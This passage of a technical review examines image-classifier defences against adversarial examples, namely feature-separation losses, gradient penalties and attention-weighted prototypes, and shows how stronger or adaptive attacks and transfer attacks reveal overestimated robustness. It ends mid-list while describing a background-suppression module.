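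The CIFAR-10 results looked promising. Under 50-step untargeted PGD at 8/255, a ResNet-32 trained with the new loss reached 24.8% accuracy, compared with 3.6% for cross-entropy alone and 4.3% for cross-entropy combined with the ordinary centre loss. Placing the centres in random directions gave 18.4%, so most of the apparent gain came from the tight clusters and the rest from the arrangement of the centres. Clean accuracy stayed at 92.7%. Adversarial training of the same network gave 47.8% or 53.9%, depending on the attack used in training, with clean accuracy between 80% and 84%.

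### Why distance alone gives no guarantee

Suppose that a network can stretch input changes by a factor of up to $L$. If no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the feature vector then moves by at most $L\varepsilon$. Suppose also that an image lies exactly on its class centre, that the nearest other centre is at a distance $d$, and that the network picks the nearest centre. The boundary is halfway, so the attacker has to move the features by at least $d/2$. This requires a pixel change of at least

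$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \frac{d}{2L}.$$

With $d = 10$ and $L = 1{,}000$, the result is 0.005, or about 1.3/255. If training increases $d$ to 100 and $L$ to 10,000, the result is still 0.005, because a larger $d$ raises it only if $L$ grows by a smaller factor. To guarantee robustness at 8/255 with $L = 1{,}000$, the distance would have to exceed about 63. The formula gives a lower limit, and a particular image may need a larger change, because the network need not stretch every change by the full factor.

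The conformity loss can also fall without any gain in robustness. If every image lies on its centre and all centres are 10 apart, the loss per image is $0 - (10 + 10) = -20$. Multiplying all features and centres by ten lowers it to −200 without changing any decision or the perturbation an attacker needs. The triplet loss has a similar weakness, because multiplying the features by a constant can satisfy any margin. Pang and colleagues avoid this by fixing the length of the centres, which fixes $d$ but leaves $L$ free. With ten classes and centres of length 10, the setting they used, neighbouring centres are about 14.9 apart. An attack at 8/255 can therefore move an image from its centre to the boundary if the network stretches the perturbation by a factor of about 240.

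Ordinary networks provide a direct test of whether separation is enough, because long training already produces well-separated clusters. Papyan and colleagues named this effect neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). When training continues after the network has stopped making errors on the training images, the features of each class shrink towards a single point. The class means end up equally far from their common centre and at the widest possible equal angles to each other. Pang and colleagues impose this same arrangement. Papyan and colleagues reported that the arrangement tends to appear together with better adversarial robustness.

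In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how well the arrangement persists under attack. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, long enough for the clusters to form. They then attacked the training images with 10-step PGD at 8/255, which reduced accuracy to 0%. When each attack aimed at a chosen wrong class, the features of the attacked images landed almost exactly on the centre of that class. A perturbation too small to see had therefore moved the features the whole distance between two clusters, twice as far as the decision boundary.

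In Su and colleagues' experiments, adversarially trained networks developed the same arrangement with looser clusters, and attacked images formed the same pattern as clean ones. Similar cluster geometry therefore occurs both in networks with no robustness and in fairly robust ones. Su and colleagues also found that classifying by the nearest class centre in the early layers of an ordinary network remained fairly accurate on attacked images. However, that attack was computed against the whole network, and one computed against the early layers might be more effective.

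### Which attacks exposed the defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the published CIFAR-10 models for both losses at a budget of 8/255. The table gives each model's accuracy under the four attacks separately and combined, with the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues for comparison.

| Test | Prototype conformity loss | Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
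| Clean images | 89.16% | 93.52% | 87.14% |
| Robust accuracy listed as originally reported | 32.32% | 31.4% | 47.04% |
| Self-adjusting PGD, cross-entropy loss | 8.16% | 89.48% | 44.75% |
| Self-adjusting PGD, score-ratio loss | 1.13% | 0.00% | 44.28% |
| FAB | 0.71% | 0.00% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 33.91% | 35.82% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 0.28% | 0.00% | 44.04% |

The combined figure can be lower than any single one because different attacks succeed on different images. Croce and Hein list the 32.32% figure, but Mustafa and colleagues' own figure for PGD without adversarial training is 27.2%. Both feature-separation models ended at or near zero, while the adversarially trained model lost three percentage points.

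PGD with the standard cross-entropy loss overestimated the robustness of the Max-Mahalanobis model. The model's score for a class is the negative distance to that class's centre. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the highest score was usually near 0 and all the others near −200. Scores this far apart make the gradient of the cross-entropy vanish, a case of gradient masking. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 100 steps with the cross-entropy, the model kept about 86% accuracy at every step size they tried. When they replaced the loss with the difference between the highest wrong score and the correct score, accuracy fell below 2%.

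AutoAttack avoids the problem by using a ratio of score differences. To push an image of class $y$ towards a target class $t$, it maximises

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)},$$

where $z_y$ and $z_t$ are the scores of the two classes and $z_{(n)}$ is the $n$-th highest score. Multiplying all scores by a constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the ratio unchanged, so large scores cannot hide the gradient. The attack runs against nine target classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class.

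Tramèr and colleagues first divided the scores by a large constant, which lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They then attacked the decision rule directly by minimising the distance between the image's features and the centre of each wrong class in turn. This lowered accuracy to below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

Pang and colleagues report PGD attacks on their own loss, one of which produced the 24.8% quoted above, although Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation contained no adaptive attacks. The PGD attacks were still too weak. The untargeted version maximised the distance from the correct centre, which does not necessarily bring the image closer to a wrong one. For example, a feature vector that points the same way as its class centre but is twice as long is far from that centre, yet still closer to it than to any other. The targeted version had the same objective as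 the attack of Tramèr and colleagues, who repeated it for every wrong class.

The gradient had not vanished with the conformity loss, and the original test failed mainly because its PGD attack was weak. Mustafa and colleagues ran 10 steps, each one tenth of the budget, so a pixel value that started at its original could reach the edge of its permitted range only by moving in the same direction at every step. Croce and Hein used 100 steps and five random starts, which reduced accuracy to 17.04% with the same step size and to 4.39% with steps of twice the budget. Steps that large send every pixel value to one edge of its range or the other, which Croce and Hein compare to an informed random search. They suspect that such defences reshape the loss so that following its gradient works poorly. FAB uses the gradients of the scores instead of the loss to look for the smallest perturbation that crosses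 the boundary to another class, and it was the strongest single attack on this model.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, would not have exposed either defence on its own, because it left both models with roughly the accuracy their developers had reported. Pang and colleagues had cited another gradient-free attack, SPSA, as evidence that their results did not come from gradient masking. As they gave SPSA more computation, their model's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 37.0%, approaching the white-box result. They took this agreement as confirmation, but both attacks had overestimated the model's robustness.

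Mustafa and colleagues had also checked for gradient masking. In their tests, iterative attacks were stronger than one-step attacks, white-box attacks were stronger than transfer attacks, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. When they attacked the combined training loss, including the learned centres, accuracy under PGD fell only from 27.2% to 27.09%. The defence passed all these checks but had almost no robustness, which supports the warning by Athalye and colleagues that gradients can mislead an attacker without any of the usual signs.

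Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed a test that can catch such weak attacks. For each test image, they keep the defended network's feature layers but train a new two-class output layer to separate images with small random perturbations from images at the very edge of the budget. The new classifier therefore has at least one known adversarial example within the budget, which a competent attack should be able to find. To pass, an attack needed a success rate of 95%. The original PGD attack on the conformity-loss model failed, as did the original attacks on ten of the twelve other defences. FAB kept a success rate of 100% on the conformity-loss model even when they made the adversarial examples harder to find.

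It is unclear whether separation losses add anything when combined with adversarial training. Pang and colleagues reported 55.0% robust accuracy for their loss with adversarial training, against 53.9% for adversarial training alone. AutoAttack reduced the combined model's accuracy to 43.48%, slightly below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' much larger network. Croce and Hein did not test Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained baseline, so the loss may have helped a little or not at all. Mao and colleagues combined adversarial training with metric learning, the family of methods that includes the triplet loss. Their network's accuracy fell less, from a reported 50.03% to 47.41% under AutoAttack.

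### Limiting the network's sensitivity

The formula $d/(2L)$ suggests a more direct defence, which is to limit $L$. Input-gradient regularisation does so approximately, by adding the size of the loss gradient on clean images to the training loss. By the same arithmetic as for a linear classifier, a small perturbation can raise the loss by at most about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, train with

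$$\lambda_{\text{CE}}\, L_{\text{CE}}(x,y) + \lambda_{\text{GN}}\, \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\, \|\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}}(x,y)\|_1.$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, and the constant $\sigma = 0.225$ accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. The weights $\lambda_{\text{CE}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{GN}}$ are 0.8 and 1.2. The second term estimates how much an attack could raise the loss. It replaces the search for an attack that adversarial training runs on every image, so the network never trains on attacked images. This method takes more computation than ordinary training because it has to differentiate the gradient itself.

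They tested the method on ImageNet with Swin-B, a vision transformer. Accuracy under attack refers to AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At 4/255, the penalty reached about 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the training time. It requires no attack during training, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about as much as adversarial training did. The comparison at 1/255 and 2/255 slightly favours the penalty, since adversarial training used perturbations of 4/255 and might have done better there with smaller ones.

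Earlier gradient penalties had done worse on large datasets, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace this to the activation function, the nonlinear function between a network's layers. Many convolutional networks use ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. A ReLU network may therefore have a small gradient at the clean image and a large one right next to it. They trained two copies of a pretrained ResNet-50 with the penalty, one with ReLU and one with a smooth activation function. The ReLU network lost much of its clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness, while the smooth network nearly matched its adversarially trained counterpart on both measures.

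A small gradient on a clean image doesn't show that a network is robust, because a very confident network has a tiny cross-entropy gradient either way. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 images, and 10-step PGD failed to fool it on 0.25% of them. The gradient averaged 0.030 on those images and 3,021 on the rest, but AutoAttack fooled the network on every image. Penalising the loss gradient could in principle push training towards this false robustness. However, the 51.58% holds under AutoAttack, which includes a score-ratio loss designed to work even when the network's scores are overconfident.

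*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reported robustness close to that of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. At perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 8/255, adversarially trained models were about 5% more robust than the best gradient-regularised models but took more than twice as long to train. The evaluation included gradient-free attacks but predates AutoAttack.

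A related method penalises the size of the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel value. The usual measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Jacobian of the scores does not depend on the predicted probabilities, so it does not vanish when the network is confident. Computing it exactly is slow because each class needs its own backward pass. For the 200 species of CUB and a 224 by 224 colour image, the Jacobian has about 30 million entries.

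Croce and Hein tested a Jacobian-based defence by Chan and colleagues, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 15.5% to 0.26%. That method trains the Jacobian to look like a natural image and does not directly limit its size, so its failure is weak evidence against the Frobenius penalty.

All these results for gradient and Jacobian methods come from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report only the average over its 1,000 classes, so the effect on similar classes is unknown. Penalizing sensitivity lowered clean accuracy by about six points on ImageNet, and it may lower it more on fine-grained data such as bird species. If two images differ by at most $D$ at any pixel, a network with stretching factor $L$ can place their features at most $LD$ apart. When two species reliably differ only in beak colour, the network needs to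 react strongly to a small change in a few pixels, which the penalty discourages.

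## Attention-weighted class prototypes

The prototype conformity loss and similar losses separate classes using feature vectors that describe the whole image. Two albatross species may differ only in the beak, so most of the vector describes features they share. Nakka and Salzmann separate classes region by region, weighting each region by attention. Their defence combines attentional pooling and ProtoPNet, the two networks whose errors on albatrosses they had examined, and they train it only on clean images.

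### Attentional pooling

A convolutional network turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image. Many such networks average these vectors and compute the class scores from the average, which gives a patch of water as much weight as a beak. Girdhar and Ramanan (2017), in *Attentional Pooling for Action Recognition*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one. They wanted to recognise human actions, where a small object such as a mug may decide the label. In their network, the score of class $k$ is

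$$s_k = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (x_t\cdot b)\,(x_t\cdot a_k),$$

where $x_t$ is the feature vector at location $t$. All classes share the learned vector $b$, so $x_t \cdot b$ measures how much a location matters in general. The vector $a_k$ belongs to class $k$, and $x_t\cdot a_k$ measures how much the location counts as evidence for that class. Over the whole grid, the two products form a class-agnostic and a class-specific attention map. The network multiplies the maps location by location and adds up the results.

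The formula comes from second-order pooling, a common technique in fine-grained recognition that gives every pair of features a separate weight for each class. With 2,048 features, that is about 4.2 million weights per class. Girdhar and Ramanan show that if each class's weight matrix is the product of two vectors, $W_k = a_k b^T$, the score reduces to the product of two attention maps. Each class then needs 2,048 weights of its own, and all classes share another 2,048.

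Suppose the shared vector gives a beak region the value 2 and a water region the value 0.1, and the vector for one species gives both regions the value 3. The beak then adds 2 × 3 = 6 to that species' score, and the water adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. An attacker can change both factors. A perturbation that raises the water's shared value from 0.1 to 1 raises its contribution from 0.3 to 3. Low attention to the background in a clean image therefore does not guarantee that the background will have little influence in an attacked one.

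### ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed ProtoPNet so that a person can follow how it reaches a decision. For birds, it divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 regions and learns 10 prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all. It classifies an image in four steps:

1. For each prototype $p$, it computes the squared distance $d^2$ to the feature vector of every region.
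2. It converts each distance into a similarity, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite.
3. It keeps only the highest similarity over the 49 regions.
4. It multiplies the 2,000 similarities by weights and adds them up to get the score of each class. At the start of training, the weight is 1 for a prototype of the class itself and −0.5 for any other prototype.

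In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 to a Brewer's sparrow head prototype. The formula gives squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31 for these scores. Similarity rises steeply close to a prototype and is almost flat far from it.

ProtoPNet's training loss adds two terms to the cross-entropy. The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any region of the image and any prototype of its class. The separation cost is minus the smallest squared distance between any region and any prototype of another class. Training then replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from the training images of its class, so every prototype corresponds to part of a real image. The last stage adjusts only the final layer's weights.

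On images cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet built on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, classified 76.1% correctly, compared with 74.6% for VGG-16 without prototypes. With five other networks, the effect of adding prototypes ranged from a gain of 2.9 percentage points to a loss of 3.5. Because a prototype's highest similarity can come from any region of an image, some prototypes represent background. Chen and colleagues identify these prototypes by the mixture of species among their nearest training regions and can remove them automatically. Nakka and Salzmann use attention to reduce the influence of such prototypes.

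### How the defence combines the two networks

The defended network has one shared feature extractor and two branches, each of which can classify images on its own. The attention branch is an attentional pooling network. The prototype branch is a ProtoPNet, modified only to multiply each similarity by the attention at that location before picking the highest one. The attention branch produces one map per class, and the attention at each location is the highest value there across all the maps.

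Take an image with only two regions and the following values:

| | Beak | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Squared distance to the nearest prototype of its own class | 0.5 | 4 |
| Squared distance to the nearest prototype of another class | 2 | 1 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that the same prototype is nearest to both regions in each row. The own-class prototype has a similarity of 1.10 to the beak and 0.22 to the water, while the other prototype has similarities of 0.41 and 0.69. In an ordinary ProtoPNet, the own-class prototype scores 1.10 and the other scores 0.69, which comes entirely from the water. After multiplication by the attention values, the scores are 0.99 and 0.36, so the own-class prototype's lead grows from 0.41 to 0.62.

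If an attacker could swap the two attention values without changing the distances, the other class would win by 0.62 to 0.20. In practice, a perturbation that changes the attention also changes the distances, because both depend on the same features. But the attention map is a maximum over 200 species, so an attacker needs to make only one species' map respond to the water for the water to affect the decision again.

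### The clustering and separation losses

Attention does not by itself move the prototypes of different classes apart, so Nakka and Salzmann add two losses. For an image of class $y$ with $N$ regions, attention values $a_t$ and own-class prototypes $P_y$, they are

$$L_{\text{clst}} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} a_t \min_{p\in P_y}\|x_t-p\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sep}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} a_t \min_{p\notin P_y}\|x_t-p\|^2.$$

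The clustering loss pulls the regions with high attention towards the nearest prototype of their own class. The separation loss pushes them away from the nearest prototype of any other class. With the values in the table, the clustering loss is

$$0.9\times 0.5 + 0.1\times 4 = 0.85,$$

and the separation loss is

$$-(0.9\times 2 + 0.1\times 1) = -1.9.$$

The beak contributes 1.8 of the 1.9, so training mostly moves the beak features away from other species. ProtoPNet's costs for the same image are 0.5 and −1, since they use only the closest pair. For the separation cost, that pair is the water and the other class's prototype, so ProtoPNet would move the background features away from that prototype.

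Although the method is called *maximal separation*, it weights the clustering loss far more heavily than the separation loss. Nakka and Salzmann multiply the clustering loss by 10 or 100, depending on the dataset and network, and the separation loss by 0.08, a ratio of 125 or 1,250 to one. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, used a ratio of ten to one when they retrained the original ProtoPNet with its developers' settings.

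### Attention maps borrowed from other images

The two losses barely affect regions with low attention, which can therefore lie close to any prototype, including an informative one such as a beak. Nakka and Salzmann first tried to control these regions with inverted attention, such as $1 - a_t$, but this made training unstable. Instead, they compute the losses for each image with the attention maps of every image in the batch, the group of images that the network processes in one training step. For image $i$ in a batch of $B$ images, the full term is

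$$L_{\text{reg}}(i) = \sum_{j=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{N} a_j^t\left(\lambda_1 \min_{p\in P_{y_i}}\|x_i^t-p\|^2 - \lambda_2 \min_{p\notin P_{y_i}}\|x_i^t-p\|^2\right),$$

where $a_j^t$ is the attention of image $j$ at location $t$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the weights of the two losses.

Suppose the batch has one other image, whose attention is 0.2 where the first image shows a beak and 0.8 where the first image shows water. Its map adds $0.2\times 0.5 + 0.8\times 4 = 3.3$ to the clustering loss of the first image. The water contributes 3.2 of this, so training pulls it strongly towards a prototype of the image's own class. Nakka and Salzmann found that each class typically ends up with a single background prototype, and that these prototypes tend to gather in one place across classes. They expect them to have almost no effect on the decision, because the prototype branch multiplies their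 similarities by low attention values.

The distances in the formula do not depend on $j$, so the attention values of all the images can be summed first, and every image in the batch has the same weight at a given location, equal to the batch's total attention there. In the example, the weights are 1.1 for the first location and 0.9 for the second, which gives a clustering loss of 4.15 and a separation loss of −3.1 for the first image. Nakka and Salzmann use batches of 75 images, so an image's own map is only one of 75 terms in each weight. As printed, the loss therefore weights locations by where the network usually attends in a cropped photograph, and hardly at all by where the bird's beak is in a particular one. Only the prototype branch's multiplication by attention remains specific to the image.

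The total training loss is the sum of this term and the cross-entropy losses of the two branches. Training updates the new layers for 5 epochs with the feature extractor fixed, then the whole network for 25 more. As in ProtoPNet, it then replaces each prototype with a region from a training image and adjusts the final layer. None of these steps requires an attack, so the method needs almost no more computation than the networks it builds on.

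### Measured robustness on birds and cars

Nakka and Salzmann tested the defence on CUB and Stanford Cars, with all images cropped to the object and resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Their main attack was 10-step PGD at budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. They attacked the whole system by increasing the sum of the two branches' cross-entropy losses, and also attacked the attention branch alone. The table gives accuracy on CUB for networks built on VGG-16.

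| Network | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentional pooling | 78.0% | 23.5% | 11.7% |
| Attentional pooling with prototype conformity loss | 80.0% | 23.5% | 9.6% |
| Attentional pooling with triplet loss | 81.0% | 26.5% | 8.5% |
| Defence, attention branch | 80.4% | 35.3% | 21.8% |
| ProtoPNet | 69.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Defence, prototype branch | 73.2% | 38.4% | 30.1% |

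The attention branch and the plain attentional pooling network have the same architecture at inference, so the increase from 11.7% to 21.8% must come from training. The conformity and triplet losses, which act on whole-image features, raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy at the larger budget. This fits the idea that separation has to happen at the level of regions, at least on VGG-16. On ResNet-34, however, the conformity loss raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 5.8% to 11.6%, while the defence's attention branch reached 19.8%.

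ProtoPNet's 0.0% accuracy under attack is credible, since Hoffmann and colleagues also measured 0.0% with the same attack on versions built on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Its clean accuracy of 69.0% is less typical, about 7 points below the 76.1% that Chen and colleagues reported for VGG-16. The defended prototype branch is also below 76.1%, so the apparent gain in clean accuracy may reflect a poorly trained baseline.

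To see which parts of the method matter, Nakka and Salzmann trained versions with one or both losses removed. They again tested on CUB with VGG-16, using PGD at 8/255.

| Losses added | Attention branch, clean | Attention branch, PGD | Prototype branch, clean | Prototype branch, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.7% | 14.07% | 75.7% | 13.76% |
| Separation only | 79.6% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |
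| Clustering only | 80.0% | 19.3% | 73.7% | 18.7% |
| Both | 80.4% | 21.8% | 73.2% | 30.1% |

The separation loss alone reduced the robust accuracy of both branches to zero, which is worse than using neither loss. A likely reason is that the network can lower this loss without limit by enlarging all its features, as it can with the conformity loss, and this adds no robustness. The clustering loss prevents this because enlarging the features also increases the distance from each region to its own prototype. When used with the clustering loss, the separation loss adds 2.5 points in the attention branch and 11.4 in the prototype branch.

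On Stanford Cars the pattern is similar. With VGG-16, PGD at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 6.93% for attentional pooling and 21.7% for the defence's attention branch. ProtoPNet fell to 0.00% and the prototype branch to 32.9%. The defence did lower clean accuracy here, from 91.2% for attentional pooling to 88.5% for the attention branch. The slightly deeper VGG-19 was more accurate under attack, with 33.4% for the attention branch and 38.5% for the prototype branch.

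Nakka and Salzmann also trained a detector to recognise attacked images by how far their features lie from the usual features of each class. The detector's area under the ROC curve was about 20% higher when the networks were trained with their losses than with the baseline networks. This result holds only for adversarially trained networks. They do not describe an attack that tries to fool the classifier and the detector together, which an informed attacker would attempt.

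### Comparison with adversarial training

Nakka and Salzmann conclude that the defence can match and sometimes outperform adversarial training. They compare it with fast adversarial training, which trains on one-step FGSM images with a random starting point, at a budget of 8/255. The following figures are for attentional pooling and the defence's attention branch, both built on VGG-16.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
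|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Attentional pooling, adversarially trained | 54.9% | 41.2% | 16.9% |
| CUB | Defence alone | 80.4% | 35.3% | 21.8% |
| CUB | Defence with adversarial training | 63.1% | 50.8% | 28.0% |
| Cars | Attentional pooling, adversarially trained | 86.2% | 78.7% | 50.8% |
| Cars | Defence alone | 88.5% | 46.5% | 21.7% |
| Cars | Defence with adversarial training | 84.8% | 76.6% | 51.1% |

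On birds, the defence alone beat the adversarially trained network at 8/255 but did worse at 2/255, and its clean accuracy was more than 25 points higher. On cars, adversarial training was far more robust, with more than twice the defence's accuracy at 8/255, and it lowered clean accuracy by only 5 points, from 91.2% to 86.2%. The claim that the defence matches adversarial training therefore holds only on birds at the larger budget. Adding the defence to adversarial training helped on birds. On cars, it made almost no difference with VGG-16 but raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 50.7% to 58.2% with VGG-19.

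The adversarially trained baselines on birds also look weak. Hoffmann and colleagues applied fast adversarial training to an ordinary ProtoPNet built on ResNet-34 and reached 24.2% accuracy on CUB under 10-step PGD at 8/255, while Nakka and Salzmann's corresponding baseline reached 18.4%. With the same underlying network, Nakka and Salzmann's defence alone reached 19.8% in the attention branch and 13.0% in the prototype branch, so a plain ProtoPNet with better adversarial training beats both. Training on images from a multi-step attack might raise the baseline further, although Nakka and Salzmann chose the one-step version because earlier work had found it about as effective.

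### The case against gradient masking

Nakka and Salzmann rule out gradient masking because accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows and transfer attacks succeed less often than white-box attacks.

The first observation is weak evidence, because the conformity-loss network passed the same check and then fell to 0.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Some of the networks also lost suspiciously little accuracy as the budget grew. With ResNet-34 on CUB, raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered the attention branch's accuracy only from 22.5% to 19.8%, and the prototype branch's only from 14.2% to 13.0%. The adversarially trained attentional pooling network fell from 44.5% to 19.4% over the same range. Accuracy would be expected to stay nearly constant if PGD had no useful gradient to follow on a fixed share of the images.

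Their own results contradict the second observation. For the transfer attacks, they computed adversarial examples with 10-step PGD on two ordinary classifiers, built on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, and then showed them to the defended networks. DenseNet-121 has a very different architecture, and its examples did little harm. The examples from VGG-16 were more effective than white-box PGD against both branches of the defended VGG-16 on CUB:

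| Defended VGG-16 on CUB | White-box PGD, 8/255 | Transfer from an ordinary VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention branch | 21.8% | 12.9% |
| Prototype branch | 30.1% | 15.4% |

A transfer attack that beats a white-box attack is the best-known sign of gradient masking. The budget of the transfer attacks is 8/255 in the main text but 2/255 in the heading of the results table's VGG-16 column. If the heading is right, the contradiction is greater, because white-box PGD at 2/255 left the two branches with 35.3% and 38.4% accuracy.

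The same thing happened in other networks. With a transfer budget of 8/255, the VGG-16 examples beat white-box PGD in six of the ten combinations of dataset, underlying network and branch. The difference was less than 2 points in two of these six, and 9.5 points for the prototype branch on Stanford Cars with VGG-16. Against ResNet-34, the transfer attack was much weaker than white-box PGD, as expected.

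These results also change the comparison with adversarial training. Every attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, so the true figure at 8/255 is at most 12.9% for the attention branch and 15.4% for the prototype branch. Both limits are above the 10.3% of the adversarially trained ProtoPNet but below the 16.9% of the adversarially trained attentional pooling network, which is also an upper limit. Transfer attacks from VGG-16 left the attentional pooling network with 54.6% accuracy, so they don't lower its limit.

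On CUB, adversarial training lowered the prototype branch's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 30.1% to 28.6% with VGG-16 and from 31.0% to 28.7% with VGG-19. Training on attacks at the same budget as the test would normally raise this accuracy a great deal, so the drop also suggests that PGD overestimates the robustness of the network trained on clean images.

The similarity formula suggests that PGD could fail when prototypes are far away. If $d$ is the distance between a region and a prototype, the slope of the similarity is about $-2/(d(d^2+1))$. Its size is 0.47 at a squared distance of 2 and 0.015 at a squared distance of 25. The farther away the prototypes of the other classes are, the weaker the gradient toward them, even if the network is sensitive enough for a small perturbation to cover the distance. The prototype branch also keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype,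 so at every step the gradient for that prototype comes from a single region, and the attack may never find a different region that would be easier to move.

An adaptive attack could avoid both problems by directly minimising the distance between the image's regions and the prototypes of a chosen wrong class, while raising attention on those regions. Tramèr and colleagues broke the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss in a similar way. The attack would have to try many of the 199 wrong species, since the best target differs from image to image. It should also use only the loss of the branch that makes the decision, because raising the other branch's loss may use up part of the perturbation budget without helping to change the decision.

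No published work appears to test this defence with AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. Nakka's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Deep Neural Networks using Adversarial Attacks* (2022), devotes a chapter to the defence but has no section on either. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a later method that uses class prototypes, but that method includes adversarial training, and the results are for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The robust accuracy of Nakka and Salzmann's defence is therefore unknown, apart from the upper limits from their own attacks.

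### Attacks on prototype explanations

Nakka and Salzmann present interpretability as a second benefit of the defence. In their examples, PGD lowers the similarity scores of the defended network, but the prototypes with the highest scores still belong to the correct species. These attacks target the label, but an attacker can also target the explanation, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with the original ProtoPNet.

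One attack on prototype-based classifiers starts with a correctly classified bird image and a prototype that matches a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matches the bird's head. It then uses 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255 to raise the prototype's similarity to a different region and lower its similarity to the original one. In one example, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach after the attack, with a higher similarity than it had had to the real head. The network still classified the images in these examples correctly. In a test on 200 correctly classified images, the attack counted as a success if any of the five best-matching prototypes moved to another region. It succeeded on 99.5% of images with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Fast adversarial training reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points.

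This weakens the diagnosis, based on the albatross images, that led to the defence. If a small perturbation can move a match almost anywhere, the region that the network highlights under attack may have little to do with how similar two species look. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test the defended network, but they suggest examining it in future work.

In their second experiment, which needed no attacker, they compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen bird species as low-quality JPEG files and left the images of the other 100 species unchanged. With ResNet-18, the trained network classified 80.19% of test images correctly when the test images of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 44.75% when no test images were. The network had learned to use compression as evidence of the species, but a viewer could not tell this from the prototypes because the highlighted regions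 still showed ordinary parts of birds. Compressing a random half of all training images removed most of the problem.

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) changed the prototypes instead of the images. They trained ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, on CUB. They then replaced each prototype with the region from photographs of cars whose features were most similar, and adjusted the network further. The best of three networks classified 87.2% of birds correctly with bird prototypes and 85.7% with car prototypes. For one bird, the most important evidence was the similarity between its eye and a car's headlight. Regions that look very different can therefore be close in feature space, so a picture of a prototype is a poor guide to what the network has learned.

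They also built backdoors into PIP-Net, a related network, for skin lesions and bone X-rays. A backdoor makes a network change its prediction whenever a specific small pattern appears in the image, here a patch in one corner. The patch changed the diagnosis in about 85% of cases, and the attackers could train the network to give almost the same explanation with the patch as without it. This attack requires control over the network's training, a much stronger assumption than the ability to alter a test image by 8/255.

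## Suppressing image regions and classifying by parts

Nakka and Salzmann's defence gives the background less weight in the decision. Several fine-grained classifiers go further and suppress whole regions, but *suppression* has two opposite meanings here. Background suppression lowers the network's response to regions that carry little information about the class, while salient-region suppression weakens the most informative region so that the network must learn other cues.

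Both are meant to raise clean accuracy, and the papers introducing the methods below report no results under attack, so any effect on robustness has to be inferred from how the methods work. There is more evidence on models that first recognise an object's parts, because their developers tested them under attack.

### Background suppression

Chou, Kao and Lin (2023), in *Fine-grained Visual Classification with High-temperature Refinement and Background Suppression*, built HERBS, a set of modules that can extend a convolutional network or a vision transformer. Its background suppression module has five steps:

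1. At each of four depths of the network, a linear classifier computes a score for every class at every location of the feature grid.
2. The module turns the scores at each location into probabilities and takes the highest one as the confidence of that location.
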